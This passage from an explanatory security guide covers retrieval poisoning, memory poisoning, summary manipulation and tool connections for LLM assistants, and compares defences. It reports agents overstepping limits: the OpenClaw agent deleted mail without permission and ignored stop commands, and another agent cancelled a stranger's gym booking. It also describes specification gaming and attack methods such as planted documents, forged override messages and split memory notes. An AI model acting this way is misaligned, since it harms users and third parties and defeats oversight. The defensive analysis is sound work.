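However, the headline figures should be heavily discounted, partly because the test stores were tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 honest passages and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half the store was false. The MS-MARCO store, with 9,139 honest passages, is closer to a real one, and it produced the lowest success rate. Even there, a planted text reached the top five for 66% of questions, and the model gave the false answer almost as often. The models were also small (4 to 8 billion parameters), each result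 comes from one run, and the researchers tested no defences. In another experiment in the paper, apparently with the same settings, one model's Natural Questions result was 71% instead of 88%.

The study is decent evidence that a model will often treat a single well-written false document as true once the search has found it, but weak evidence about how often the search would find one among a company's millions of passages.

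Planted text can also contain instructions. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, relied on the assistant retrieving a hostile email.

### Attackers who can only ask questions

Someone who can't write to the store may still learn what it contains. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a document, or a good guess at one, and wants to know whether it is in the store. Tran and colleagues describe a method in which the attacker hides some words of the document and asks the system to fill them in. If the system can, it has probably retrieved the original. In Xu and colleagues' method, the attacker asks questions that are easy to answer only with the document at hand.

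Neither method is conclusive, because the model may have learned the text in training or be able to guess the words. Tran and colleagues report that one way to correct for this is to ask a comparison system the same questions without the document, to see how hard they are.

The fact that a document is in the store can be sensitive. A complaint in a law firm's case store reveals who the client is, and a letter in a hospital's store reveals who the patient is.

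The attacker can also try to copy the store's contents by querying the model. Each query has one part that steers the search towards a topic and another that asks the model to repeat what it retrieved. Tran and colleagues report that random text from the web works as the steering part. They also report that a more advanced attack uses each leaked passage to choose the next query, gradually extracting more of the store.

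It is hard to say how much of a typical store an attacker could extract. According to Xu and colleagues, studies measure leakage in ways that can't be directly compared, such as how well an attack detects whether a given document is in the store or how many passages it copies exactly.

For the company assistant, correct permission filtering removes most of this risk, because an employee can't extract or detect a document that the search never considers for them. The risk is much larger for a public help bot built on old support tickets, where every visitor searches the same store. As with fine-tuned models, the store should contain only what its least trusted user may read. Where that's impossible, defences include *differential privacy*, which adds carefully measured randomness so that no single document changes the output much. Xu and colleagues note that such controls commonly reduce speed,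 search quality or usefulness.

### A stolen index

An attacker who steals the index can usually read its contents without querying the system, because most indexes store the text of each chunk next to its embedding.

Some companies store the text elsewhere and wrongly treat the embeddings as harmless. An attacker can reconstruct text from its embedding, which is called *embedding inversion*. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the guess, repeatedly. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as well as full names from clinical notes.

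The attacker needs access to the same embedding model, which is easy to get if the model is public. A typical chunk is far longer than 32 tokens, and longer texts are harder to recover word for word, but a partial recovery can still reveal that the company is about to close a factory. An index and its backups therefore need the same access controls, encryption and deletion rules as the source documents. Researchers have also built ways to search encrypted embeddings, though these again reduce speed or search quality.

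### What the defences achieve

Most retrieval defences inspect the passages after the search and before the model answers. Several look for signs that one person wrote a group of passages. TrustRAG groups the passages by embedding, drops tight clusters and has the model resolve remaining conflicts. A filter by Cheng and colleagues, also called RAGuard but unrelated to the system above, removes passages with unusual wording or a suspiciously close match to the question. Other defences compare the passages' claims. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage and combines them, and ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other.

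Chen and colleagues ran eight defences under the same conditions, on HotpotQA's full store of 5.2 million passages. They compared PoisonedRAG with Divide and Doubt, their own attack, which writes the planted texts in different styles and uses one of them to cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. Each attack planted five texts and the system retrieved five. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the false claim and not the true one. These are averages over three models:

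| Defence | PoisonedRAG succeeded | Divide and Doubt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 6% | 64% |
| Astute RAG | 48% | 63% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |

TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG are clearly the best defences here, and even the stronger attack usually failed against them. But Divide and Doubt generated its texts without feedback from any defence. An attacker who tailored the texts to TrustRAG would probably do better, as adaptive attackers did against the injection defences.

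The bottom rows are a slightly unfair test of the defences that compare claims, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, because both rely on honest passages outnumbering false ones. With five planted texts and five places, there may be no honest passage left to compare. When honest evidence does dominate, only RobustRAG can provide a proof that an answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes, up to a fixed number of passages. Xu and colleagues report that this guarantee covered 69% to 71% of questions on a multiple-choice test and 31% to 38% on its open-ended version.

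How well a detector works can depend on how many texts the attacker plants. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested a detector based on retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 answers containing the false claim when the attacker had planted one text, but none when the attacker had planted five.

They also found that the usual way of counting successful attacks can hide a defence's effect. Many studies count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output, which includes answers that reject it, such as "one source claims X, which looks wrong". With one planted text on HotpotQA, that method gave 60 successes in 100 both with and without TrustRAG. When a model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the count was 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it. The researchers read the 20 cases where TrustRAG seemed to have introduced a new false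 answer and confirmed only six.

Under the same judge, a prompt telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made things worse, raising the count from 35 to 61, and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The test used one small model, so this may not hold for others. Still, this kind of instruction is probably the most common defence in real system prompts, and a company relying on it should test whether it helps.

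### Defences that recognise the benchmark

Some filters may do well in tests because the planted texts are easy to spot for reasons unrelated to their being false. PoisonedRAG's texts begin with the exact question, which few ordinary documents do. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted only the copied question from the original attack texts. The search still found 93% of them, but the share that Cheng and colleagues' filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

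Kumar and Sahaym then looked at 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted texts containing the question, and five others used texts that stood out by their length or repetition. The published detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how well those defences would detect an attacker who avoids these giveaways, though the defences may still be useful.

*RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a defence based only on the surface of the text works in "exactly the space the attacker controls." A false notice about a change of bank can be as fluent, relevant and well formatted as a true one.

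### What the defences cost

A filter that discards honest documents causes the failure described earlier, in which the right passage never reaches the model. Kumar and Sahaym measured this with their own versions of several defences on four document collections. TrustRAG's first stage wrongly removed 24% of clean documents, a contradiction check based on ReliabilityRAG removed 42%, and Cheng and colleagues' filter removed about 10%. The original software might do better, but losing a quarter of honest documents would be a serious drawback in an assistant that employees use all day and attackers rarely target. Twelve of the 21 evaluations Kumar and Sahaym reviewed didn't report how many clean documents were removed at the setting intended for deployment, so a buyer should ask for that figure.

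Delay varies even more. On an ordinary desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured 125 milliseconds per question for TrustRAG's first stage and 7.3 seconds for the contradiction check. A graphics processor would shorten both. RAGuard, the layered system from 2026, makes one extra call to the answering model for each retrieved passage, so a question with five passages takes up to six calls instead of one.

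Checks that defend against poisoning can be fast without improving accuracy. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes checks that took at most about 35 milliseconds, while generating the answer took nearly 1.9 seconds. But in the paper's comparison, the system classified slightly less accurately under poisoning with the main check switched on than with no defence.

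### Controlling what enters the store

Research has concentrated on recognising false text after somebody has planted it. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 studies describe attacks that begin by planting content, but only four describe defences that begin at the store. This is odd, because at the store a company has information that an attacker can't easily fake, such as which account saved a file and when.

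A company can already limit who may add to the folders the assistant searches, keep incoming mail in a separate index from approved documents, and show the origin of each passage next to the answer. An employee who sees that the new bank details came from an outside email rather than the finance team's supplier list has a fair chance of noticing the fraud. When a payment depends on a fact such as an account number, the application should look it up in the finance system, where a planted note has no effect, rather than use similarity search.

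None of this stops an insider with legitimate write access, or an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account. So the application should also record which passages went into each answer. When somebody discovers a false document, the team can remove its chunks and embeddings from the index, find the employees who received answers based on it, and check whether the assistant saved any of it in memory.

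## What is lost or kept when a conversation is shortened or remembered?

Retrieved passages share the context window with the conversation, which grows every time the application resends it. An employee who asks the company assistant to tidy a mailbox can fill the window in one session. If an average email takes 500 tokens, 800 emails fill a 400,000-token window and 2,000 fill a million-token window. The application then has to discard some of the context, possibly including the employee's instruction to ask before deleting anything.

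### Trouble before the window is full

A model's accuracy can fall well before it reaches its context limit. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long context, and that they do worse as the input grows even when it contains everything they need. A model can therefore easily miss a due date in the 400th of 800 messages, even though the date is in its context.

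*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes another study in which agents broke prohibitions more often as the conversation got longer, even though the prohibitions were still in it. A larger context window lets the application keep more text before discarding any, but it doesn't make the model process 800 messages as reliably as eight.

### Three ways to make room

*Truncation* drops the oldest messages and keeps the latest. It takes little computation and is predictable, but people tend to give their instructions at the start, so those are dropped first. Some applications avoid this by keeping the opening messages and cutting from the middle.

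An application can also clear old tool results. In the version Salle and colleagues tested, the code keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The model can still see that it opened a certain message, and can open it again if it needs the text. Clearing removes any hostile text in that message, but not what the model wrote after reading it.

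*Compaction* replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, usually written by the same model. Many coding agents do this when the context window is 90% to 95% full. For the mailbox job, a summary might record that the assistant has reviewed 600 messages, found 240 promotional ones and still has 200 to read. That summary could be accurate and useful but still omit the rule about asking first.

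| Method | What stays | What goes | An instruction typed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The latest messages | The oldest messages | Goes first, unless the code keeps the opening |
| Clearing tool results | All messages, the record of each tool call and recent results | The contents of older results | Stays |
| Compaction | The summary, usually with the system prompt | Everything the summary leaves out | Stays only if the summary repeats it |

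In a long session, the application may compact the conversation many times, and each new summary draws on the previous one. If a summary omits a rule, later summaries can't restore it unless someone repeats it. The application can save the full history to a file and tell the model where it is, but the model has to detect that something is missing. Salle and colleagues found that providing the file did not improve task scores over ordinary summaries.

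### The inbox that an agent began to delete

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, had started deleting her mail without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Her screenshots show the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. It kept going after she told it three times to stop, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

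Yue said the routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Çıtak's *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (2026) puts the loss at over 200 messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete mail.

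The diagnosis is Yue's own, and checking it would require the summary the agent worked from. She also left open another explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files beforehand, but thought she might have missed one.

Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages after the deletions began. The application may not have passed her messages to the model until the running job ended, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. A team would need to know which happened, because only the first is a fault in ordinary code.

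### How well the explanation holds up

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The agent could list, read and delete mail, but was instructed to suggest deletions, not make them. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the application compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not approve any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted mail before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of them.

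The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the rule, but in only two of the 25 in which the summary kept it. The loss of the rule therefore probably accounts for most of the deletions, although "Continue" could itself sound like permission.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries. The agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can change the task as well as omit the rule. In one session they describe, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional mail and spam.

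Chen found the same pattern on a wider range of tasks. Each of the nine tasks paired a rule with a later request that would break it, such as a ban on emailing outsiders followed by a request to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule.

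Results varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rules in 59% of runs after compaction, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. GLM-5.1's good result came mostly from its summaries. On the five tasks with ordinary company rules, it broke them in 7% of runs after reading its own summary and in 53% after reading one by DeepSeek. A company that uses a cheaper model to write summaries should therefore test that combination, even if the main model did well with its own summaries.

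Compaction affected company-specific rules most, raising violations by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit or an approved region for new software. Violations rose by only six points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as reading out a customer's social security number. A safety test that covers only obviously dangerous actions would miss most of this problem.

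Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% figure probably overstates the rate in many real systems. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 to 300 words increased the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23% to 88% and reduced violations from 28% to 7%. Chen also checked that context length alone wasn't causing the violations, but used a context of only 5,900 tokens. Wang and colleagues' sessions give stronger evidence on this point, because the agent obeyed the rule until its context reached 100,000 tokens.

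These experiments make Yue's explanation credible, and her instruction was the kind of rule that compaction tends to lose. But the agent left the mail alone in 70 of the 100 recreated sessions, so losing a rule doesn't always lead to deletion. A leftover instruction to be proactive could also have contributed.

### How often real sessions lose a rule

Published rates for how often instructions are kept vary widely. When Wang and colleagues inserted a rule at the start of a long history, the methods they tested kept it in 17% of cases on average. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions kept 81% of users' instructions.

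Much of the gap probably comes from the test material. Wang and colleagues built some of their histories by joining more than 100 separate chats, so a summariser might reasonably have treated a rule from the first chat as no longer applying. Their average also includes methods that kept almost nothing and one model, GPT-5.4-mini, that kept between 7% and 98% depending on the setting. However, the best method kept only 28.6% of rules that were already part of real programming tasks, so artificial histories can't explain the whole gap.

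Salle and colleagues' overall figure of 19% covers every kind of instruction, but the loss varied widely by type. They took 269 instructions from 44 sessions and used a language model to judge whether the next summary preserved each one. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The sample is small, and the overall loss was 24.5% with a different judge, but the choice of judge alone is unlikely to explain a roughly sixfold difference between types.

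Asking for a summary that keeps constraints may not be enough to preserve them. In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still lost about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth nearly two were gone. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73.

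### Why task scores can hide the loss

Most agents did their jobs about as well as before, despite losing rules. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run at the lowest setting. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one of the three benchmarks, where it scored 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards.

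The researchers attribute this to the tasks having a fixed goal and the agent saving its work to disk. After compaction, it can reopen the program it was writing and see what remains to be done. It can't recover "don't use the internet" from the program, because that rule existed only in the conversation. The benchmark then runs the finished program against tests, which a program built by cheating can also pass.

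The mailbox job has the same weakness. If a company scores its assistant on how much clutter it removes, an assistant that deleted everything without asking would score very well. A useful test would state a prohibition early, force several compactions and then check whether the assistant still obeyed it.

In the coding experiment, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so something other than lost rules caused the cheating. Salle and colleagues also measured what the summaries of real sessions left out, but not whether the agent then misbehaved. The evidence that losing a rule changes behaviour comes from Chen and from Wang and colleagues.

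### Attacks on the summary

An attacker can try to get a rule dropped when a conversation is summarised. A supplier's email may be part of what the model summarises, so its text can be written to influence the summary instead of the answer. As in prompt injection, the boundary between instructions and data fails, but the harm appears later, when the assistant acts without a rule it used to follow.

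Chen's standard version of this attack led to no more violations than ordinary compaction (28% of runs against 30%). Attack texts chosen for each model were much more effective. On the five company-rule tasks, the best of several wordings led to violations in 65% of runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the standard version had led to none, 85% on GLM-5.1 and 100% on DeepSeek. Picking the best wording after seeing the results slightly overstates the attack's success, but a real attacker could also try several wordings.

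### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest protection is to put standing rules in the system prompt, which many applications leave intact during compaction. When Chen did this, compaction caused no extra violations. With the same rules elsewhere, compaction increased violations by 50 points when a user had typed them, 45 when they came from memory and 33 when a tool had returned them. The system prompt suits the company's own rules, but it doesn't help with an instruction that an employee types halfway through a job.

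An application can *pin* a rule, which means storing a copy outside the conversation and inserting it again after every compaction. Pinning reduced violations to zero on all seven models Chen tested and took about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, so the pinned rules did not make them too cautious. Pinning was less effective when a forged message claimed that the operator had withdrawn the rule. Agents then broke the rule in 17% of runs, or 10% when the pinned text stated that nothing in the conversation could override it.

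A person or a program also has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any rules to a separate list. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules. In a test with two possible answers per question, the share of answers that obeyed the rule rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

This extractor reads only the employee's messages, so a supplier's email can't add a rule to the list unless the employee pastes it in. It will also miss a rule in a policy document that the assistant opened with a tool. A real application has to notice when the employee lifts a rule, for example by writing "fine, delete them", or the assistant will keep refusing.

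Both remedies only put the rule back in the model's context, and the model can still break it, as it did in 13 of 100 sessions when Wang and colleagues restated the rule. Application code is more reliable for actions it recognises. While the agent's job is to suggest deletions, the code can withhold the delete tool or hold each deletion until the employee clicks to approve it. Summarising the conversation can't remove that check, because the check isn't in the context. An emergency stop also belongs in code, as a button that ends the agent's loop. Code can't enforce an instruction such as "be tactful with this supplier", so pinned text is still useful for such rules.

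### What the assistant remembers

Compaction carries information forward within a session, while memory carries it into later ones. The assistant's memory may hold facts, such as the employee's department, or records of earlier tasks and how they turned out. Some agents also save *procedures*, which are steps to follow for similar tasks. A bad procedure can do more harm than a bad fact because the agent carries it out.

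Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study from June, identify four ways in which an agent comes to write a memory:

- Text in the context explicitly tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what it says.
- The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as "save relevant information", and the model decides what qualifies.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and the application saves a summary to memory.
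- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a procedure.

Only the first of these requires an instruction to remember. In the other three, the model chooses what to store, so an employee may have a long file of notes without ever asking the assistant to remember anything.

Agents also differ in how they load saved memories. Hermes, an open-source agent, copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes is therefore less likely to overlook a useful note, but it places every note among the developer's instructions, regardless of who wrote it.

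### Memory faults with no attacker

Suppose the assistant saves a note that the employee works in accounts, and in March she moves to purchasing. Unless the old note is replaced, the assistant will keep sorting her mail as if she still handled invoices. If it adds a new note without removing the old one, a search may return both, and the model may use the outdated one. A saved due date is even less reliable because the supplier can change it without the assistant receiving the update. It is better for the assistant to look up facts like these each time than to rely on saved notes.

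The assistant can also store its own mistakes. If it misreads 30 June as 30 July in an email and saves the wrong date in a note, later sessions will contain the note but not the email that would correct it. The mistake will then affect every answer that uses the note.

Mixing up users is mainly a fault in application code, which has to filter notes by the employee's login just as it filters documents. Shared accounts make this difficult. If five people use the assistant through one team mailbox, it may treat them as a single person, and a note about one employee's sick leave could appear in an answer to a colleague.

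### Planting a memory

An attacker who gets a false note into an assistant's memory does not have to be present when it takes effect. One email might lead the assistant to record that invoices should always be copied to an outside address, and that note could affect every later invoice. The ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT used memory to carry its instructions into later conversations.

Dash and colleagues tested this with 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both running gpt-oss-120b. The attacker could only place text in material the agent would read, such as a web page or file. After each session, the researchers checked whether the agent had stored the attacker's message. Where a way of writing has two figures, each is for a different kind of attack.

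| What leads to the write | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember, immediate or waiting for the user to say yes | 18% / 68% | 43% / 76% |
| A standing policy, met by a false fact or a false record of past success | 8% / 32% | 65% / 73% |
| A summary saved when the session fills up or ends | 45% | 85% |
| Steps saved as a procedure | Not supported | 58% |

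On average, OpenClaw stored the planted message in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. When the researchers then started a new session with a related request, the stored message influenced OpenClaw in 17% of cases and Hermes in 65%. Combining the two stages for each kind of attack gives an average success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Hermes saves notes more freely and loads them without being asked, which makes it more helpful but also easier to poison. The exact figures may not apply to other products, because the study used only one model, and in the email and web tasks the researchers supplied the hostile text directly instead of letting the agent fetch it.

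PromptArmor, the best of the filters built for prompt injection, detected 68% of the planted messages and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Training the filters on memory attacks helped little. Plausible false statements are as hard to detect in these messages as in planted documents.

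An attacker can also split a message across several notes. One might say that a supplier has a second payment portal, another that this portal is faster, and a third might give its address. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *MemPoison* that checking notes as they are written blocks many single false records, but often misses records split across notes and notes that matter only in a particular situation, such as the month-end report. With no defence, planted notes changed the answer in 55% to 67% of cases across ten models.

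### How the design of the store changes the result

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) compared five memory systems by giving an agent a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task ran in a new session, and its context included whatever the memory system returned. The researchers appended one hostile text to a tool result in the first session and did not intervene again.

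They used a plain text and one that another model had improved by trial and error for each memory system. The last two columns show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in later tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna.

| System | What it stores | Plain text returned in later sessions | Later tasks hijacked, plain text | Later tasks hijacked, improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90% | 21% | 44% |
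| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | Several levels, including a core that stays in the context | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | Linked facts and original episodes | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Four of the systems stored at least part of the plain text in nearly every run, so most of the difference arose after storage. Graphiti could store the hostile text word for word and still return only short statements about relations that omitted it. Mem0 extracted facts before saving and kept some of the plain text in only 61% of runs. Neither design was meant as a security measure, and both can lose useful details in the same way.

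A test that ends after the first session would miss much of the danger. With the improved text and A-MEM, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in the first session in 19% of runs, and in at least one later session in 71%.

The rates fell when memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from all four areas. Memora had the highest rate, with 5.3% of later tasks hijacked, and Letta had none. The long history seems to have protected Letta, because about 15% of its later tasks were hijacked in similar mixed runs without that history. A nearly empty memory, such as a new employee's assistant would have, may therefore be easier to poison than one that has been in use for a year. Although only 5.3% of Memora's later tasks were hijacked, the attack worked at least once in 45% of its runs.

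### Labels, expiry, review and deletion

Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from and setting narrower rules for what an agent may save. They tested neither measure, though their comparison of the two agents suggests that saving less helps. The company assistant could reasonably start by saving only preferences that the employee states directly, and nothing from a session's mail or documents.

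Source labels have to come from application code, because a model can't reliably identify which text led it to write a note. The code can record what was in the context, but not which sentence influenced a note. If a session included any outside email, the safe choice is to label every note from that session as possibly influenced by an outsider. In an assistant that reads mail all day, nearly all notes will get this label, so it is useful only if the company restricts what those notes can do, for example by letting them affect the tone of a reply but never its recipients.

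Expiry dates help most with stale facts. A note that the employee is on leave should disappear when the leave ends, and a note about a project could lapse after a few months unless she confirms it. Expiry also limits how long a planted note survives, but only if copies expire with the original. When an agent rewrites an old note, the new version should keep the original expiry date and source label. Otherwise, each rewrite will let the false information last longer and remove the record of where it came from.

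Employees should be able to see and delete what the assistant has stored about them. Asking for approval before saving a note works best when the request shows where the note came from. "Copy invoices to this address" looks much less routine when the name of an unknown sender appears next to it. But if the assistant asks about every trivial preference, people will soon approve notes without reading them.

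Deleting a planted note may not remove the attack, because an agent that acts on the note may save a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the instruction. In the MemoryDojo runs with the improved text and A-MEM, 63% of the sessions in which hostile text returned from memory involved such a record.

The application should therefore log which memories each session read and wrote. With that log, a team can trace the hostile email's effects through later sessions. Without it, it is safer to restore the memory from a backup made before the email arrived, even though this loses every good note saved since. The team also has to remove the hostile text from any saved conversation or summary, or the assistant may store it again.

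## How do tools let a model act, and what does each connection add?

A hostile email or a planted note can make the assistant give a wrong answer, but the assistant can send mail or change a calendar only through a tool call. The model writes the request for that call, and application code carries it out. A team's control over the action depends on the checks in that code, the credentials it uses and the software it connects to.

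### One call, step by step

Suppose an employee writes, "Set up half an hour with Jo at the supplier on Thursday at ten." The application has already put a description of its calendar tool into the context. The description includes a *schema*, which lists the arguments and the type of each one. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Creates a calendar event and invites guests.",
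  "arguments": {
    "title": "text",
    "start": "date and time",
    "minutes": "whole number",
    "guests": "list of email addresses"
  }
}
```

The model generates a request to match:

```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Invoice query",
    "start": "2026-11-12T10:00",
    "minutes": 30,
    "guests": ["jo@supplier.example"]
  }
}
```

The calendar hasn't changed yet. The application code first checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema. It should then check whether this employee is allowed to make the request and, for example, whether inviting an outside guest needs confirmation. If the request passes, the code adds the credential, which the model never receives, and calls the calendar service. The service returns a message that it has created event 8841. The code adds that message to the context, and the model writes, "I've invited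 Jo."

A schema check rejects "next Thursday" as a start time, but it accepts any well-formed email address, including a stranger's. Many model services can force a request to fit the schema, which prevents badly formed requests but not wrong values.

The model also writes the closing message, so the assistant could report success after a failed call. For anything important, the application should display the calendar's response next to the model's message.

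### Mistakes that change something

Wrong arguments cause the most ordinary failures. The request above has no time zone, so a calendar service that defaults to London time would invite a supplier in Paris for 11 o'clock. If the address book contains two people called Jo, the model might choose the wrong one. The arguments would still match the schema in both cases, and the employee may not notice until the wrong person accepts.

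Repeated actions are another common problem. Suppose the calendar service creates the event but its reply gets lost. The code reports a timeout, the model requests the event again, and Jo receives two invitations. The same fault in a payment tool would pay the supplier twice. Payment systems usually prevent this with an *idempotency key*, a unique label for each intended action. A service that receives the same label twice acts only once. The application code has to create the label and reuse it when the model repeats a request, because if the model generated a new label each time, the service would treat each repeat as a new action.

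An agent can also reach its goal in a way the user didn't want. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, highlighted a case that ABC News had reported a day earlier. A man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, the agent from the inbox case, to book gym classes for him, and it found a way to book several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes the agent as replying that it had tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place and that the cancellation had gone through. Andrew was now third, and the agent could not put the other person back.

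Nobody attacked this agent; Andrew asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing it. The booking system also had serious faults. International Business Times UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the website showed members a booking limit that the underlying system didn't enforce, and that nothing checked whether a cancellation came from the person who had made the booking. A human member could have exploited the same faults, but few would have looked for them while booking a class.

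The Directorate calls this behaviour *specification gaming*, which means achieving an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published in May gives an example more relevant to most companies. An agent responsible for keeping a system running might disable security updates because they require restarts.

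The public evidence on the gym case comes mainly from one news report and the agent's own messages. The accounts differ on details such as whether Andrew ended up first or third, but those details don't affect the lesson for the company assistant. A developer can separate the tool that looks up free times from the tool that changes a calendar. Answering a question then never requires changing the calendar, and the code can prompt the employee for approval before making a change. The Directorate recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly where they may affect other users.

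Agents under test also reached real outside systems in 2026. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate described an evaluation in which OpenAI's models accessed the AI platform Hugging Face.

### What each kind of connection adds

So far, the calendar tool has been part of the assistant's own code, but many applications now use tools that other people wrote. MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common way to connect applications to these tools. The *host* is the application the employee uses, such as the company assistant. Inside it, a *client* manages the connection to each *server*, the program that offers the tools. The server may run on the employee's computer or belong to another company.

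When a connection opens, the client requests a list of tools. The server returns their names, descriptions and schemas, and the host copies these into the context before the employee has asked for anything. When the model requests a tool, the client forwards the request to the server and the result goes into the context. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where the server's author can add text to the model's context: the tool's description, its argument descriptions and its results.

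A local MCP server deserves the same suspicion as any other program. Unless the company isolates it, the server can usually read the employee's files as soon as it starts, even if the model never calls one of its tools.

A *browser extension* runs in a browser where the employee is already logged in to mail, the finance system and other services. It may be able to press any button the employee can press, and it reads whatever is on the page, including comments and adverts written by strangers.

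A *skill* is a package of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, that the application loads when the task comes up. Defences against prompt injection mostly treat outside text as data, but a company installs a skill so that the model will follow it. Someone therefore has to review a skill before installing it, as they would review code.

With *code execution*, the model writes a program and the application runs it. This is useful for tasks such as adding up 400 invoices. It also makes a list of approved tools a much weaker safeguard, because a program can delete files or send data without calling any tool on the list.

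| Connection | Whose credentials apply | What it can change | What text comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool | The employee's or a service account's | Whatever its code and credentials allow | The service's reply |
| Local MCP server | Those of the computer account that runs it, plus any keys in its settings | Files on the computer and anything the keys open | Descriptions and results, written by the server's author or by outsiders |
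| Remote MCP server | Those the employee or administrator grants it, plus its own | Whatever those credentials cover | The same as for a local server |
| Browser extension | The employee's logged-in sessions | Potentially anything the employee can change on a website | Page contents, including strangers' text |
| Skill | The agent's | Whatever the agent's tools and the skill's scripts can reach | Instructions, plus any script output |
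| Code execution | Those of the account that runs the code, plus any keys it can read | Files and any system the code can reach | Program output and error messages |

With *delegated access*, the employee signs in to the calendar service and approves a *token*, which lets the application act on their behalf. Each token has *scopes*, the kinds of action it covers, and these are often broader than the task requires. Permission to write to a calendar usually includes permission to delete from it, even if the assistant only creates events.

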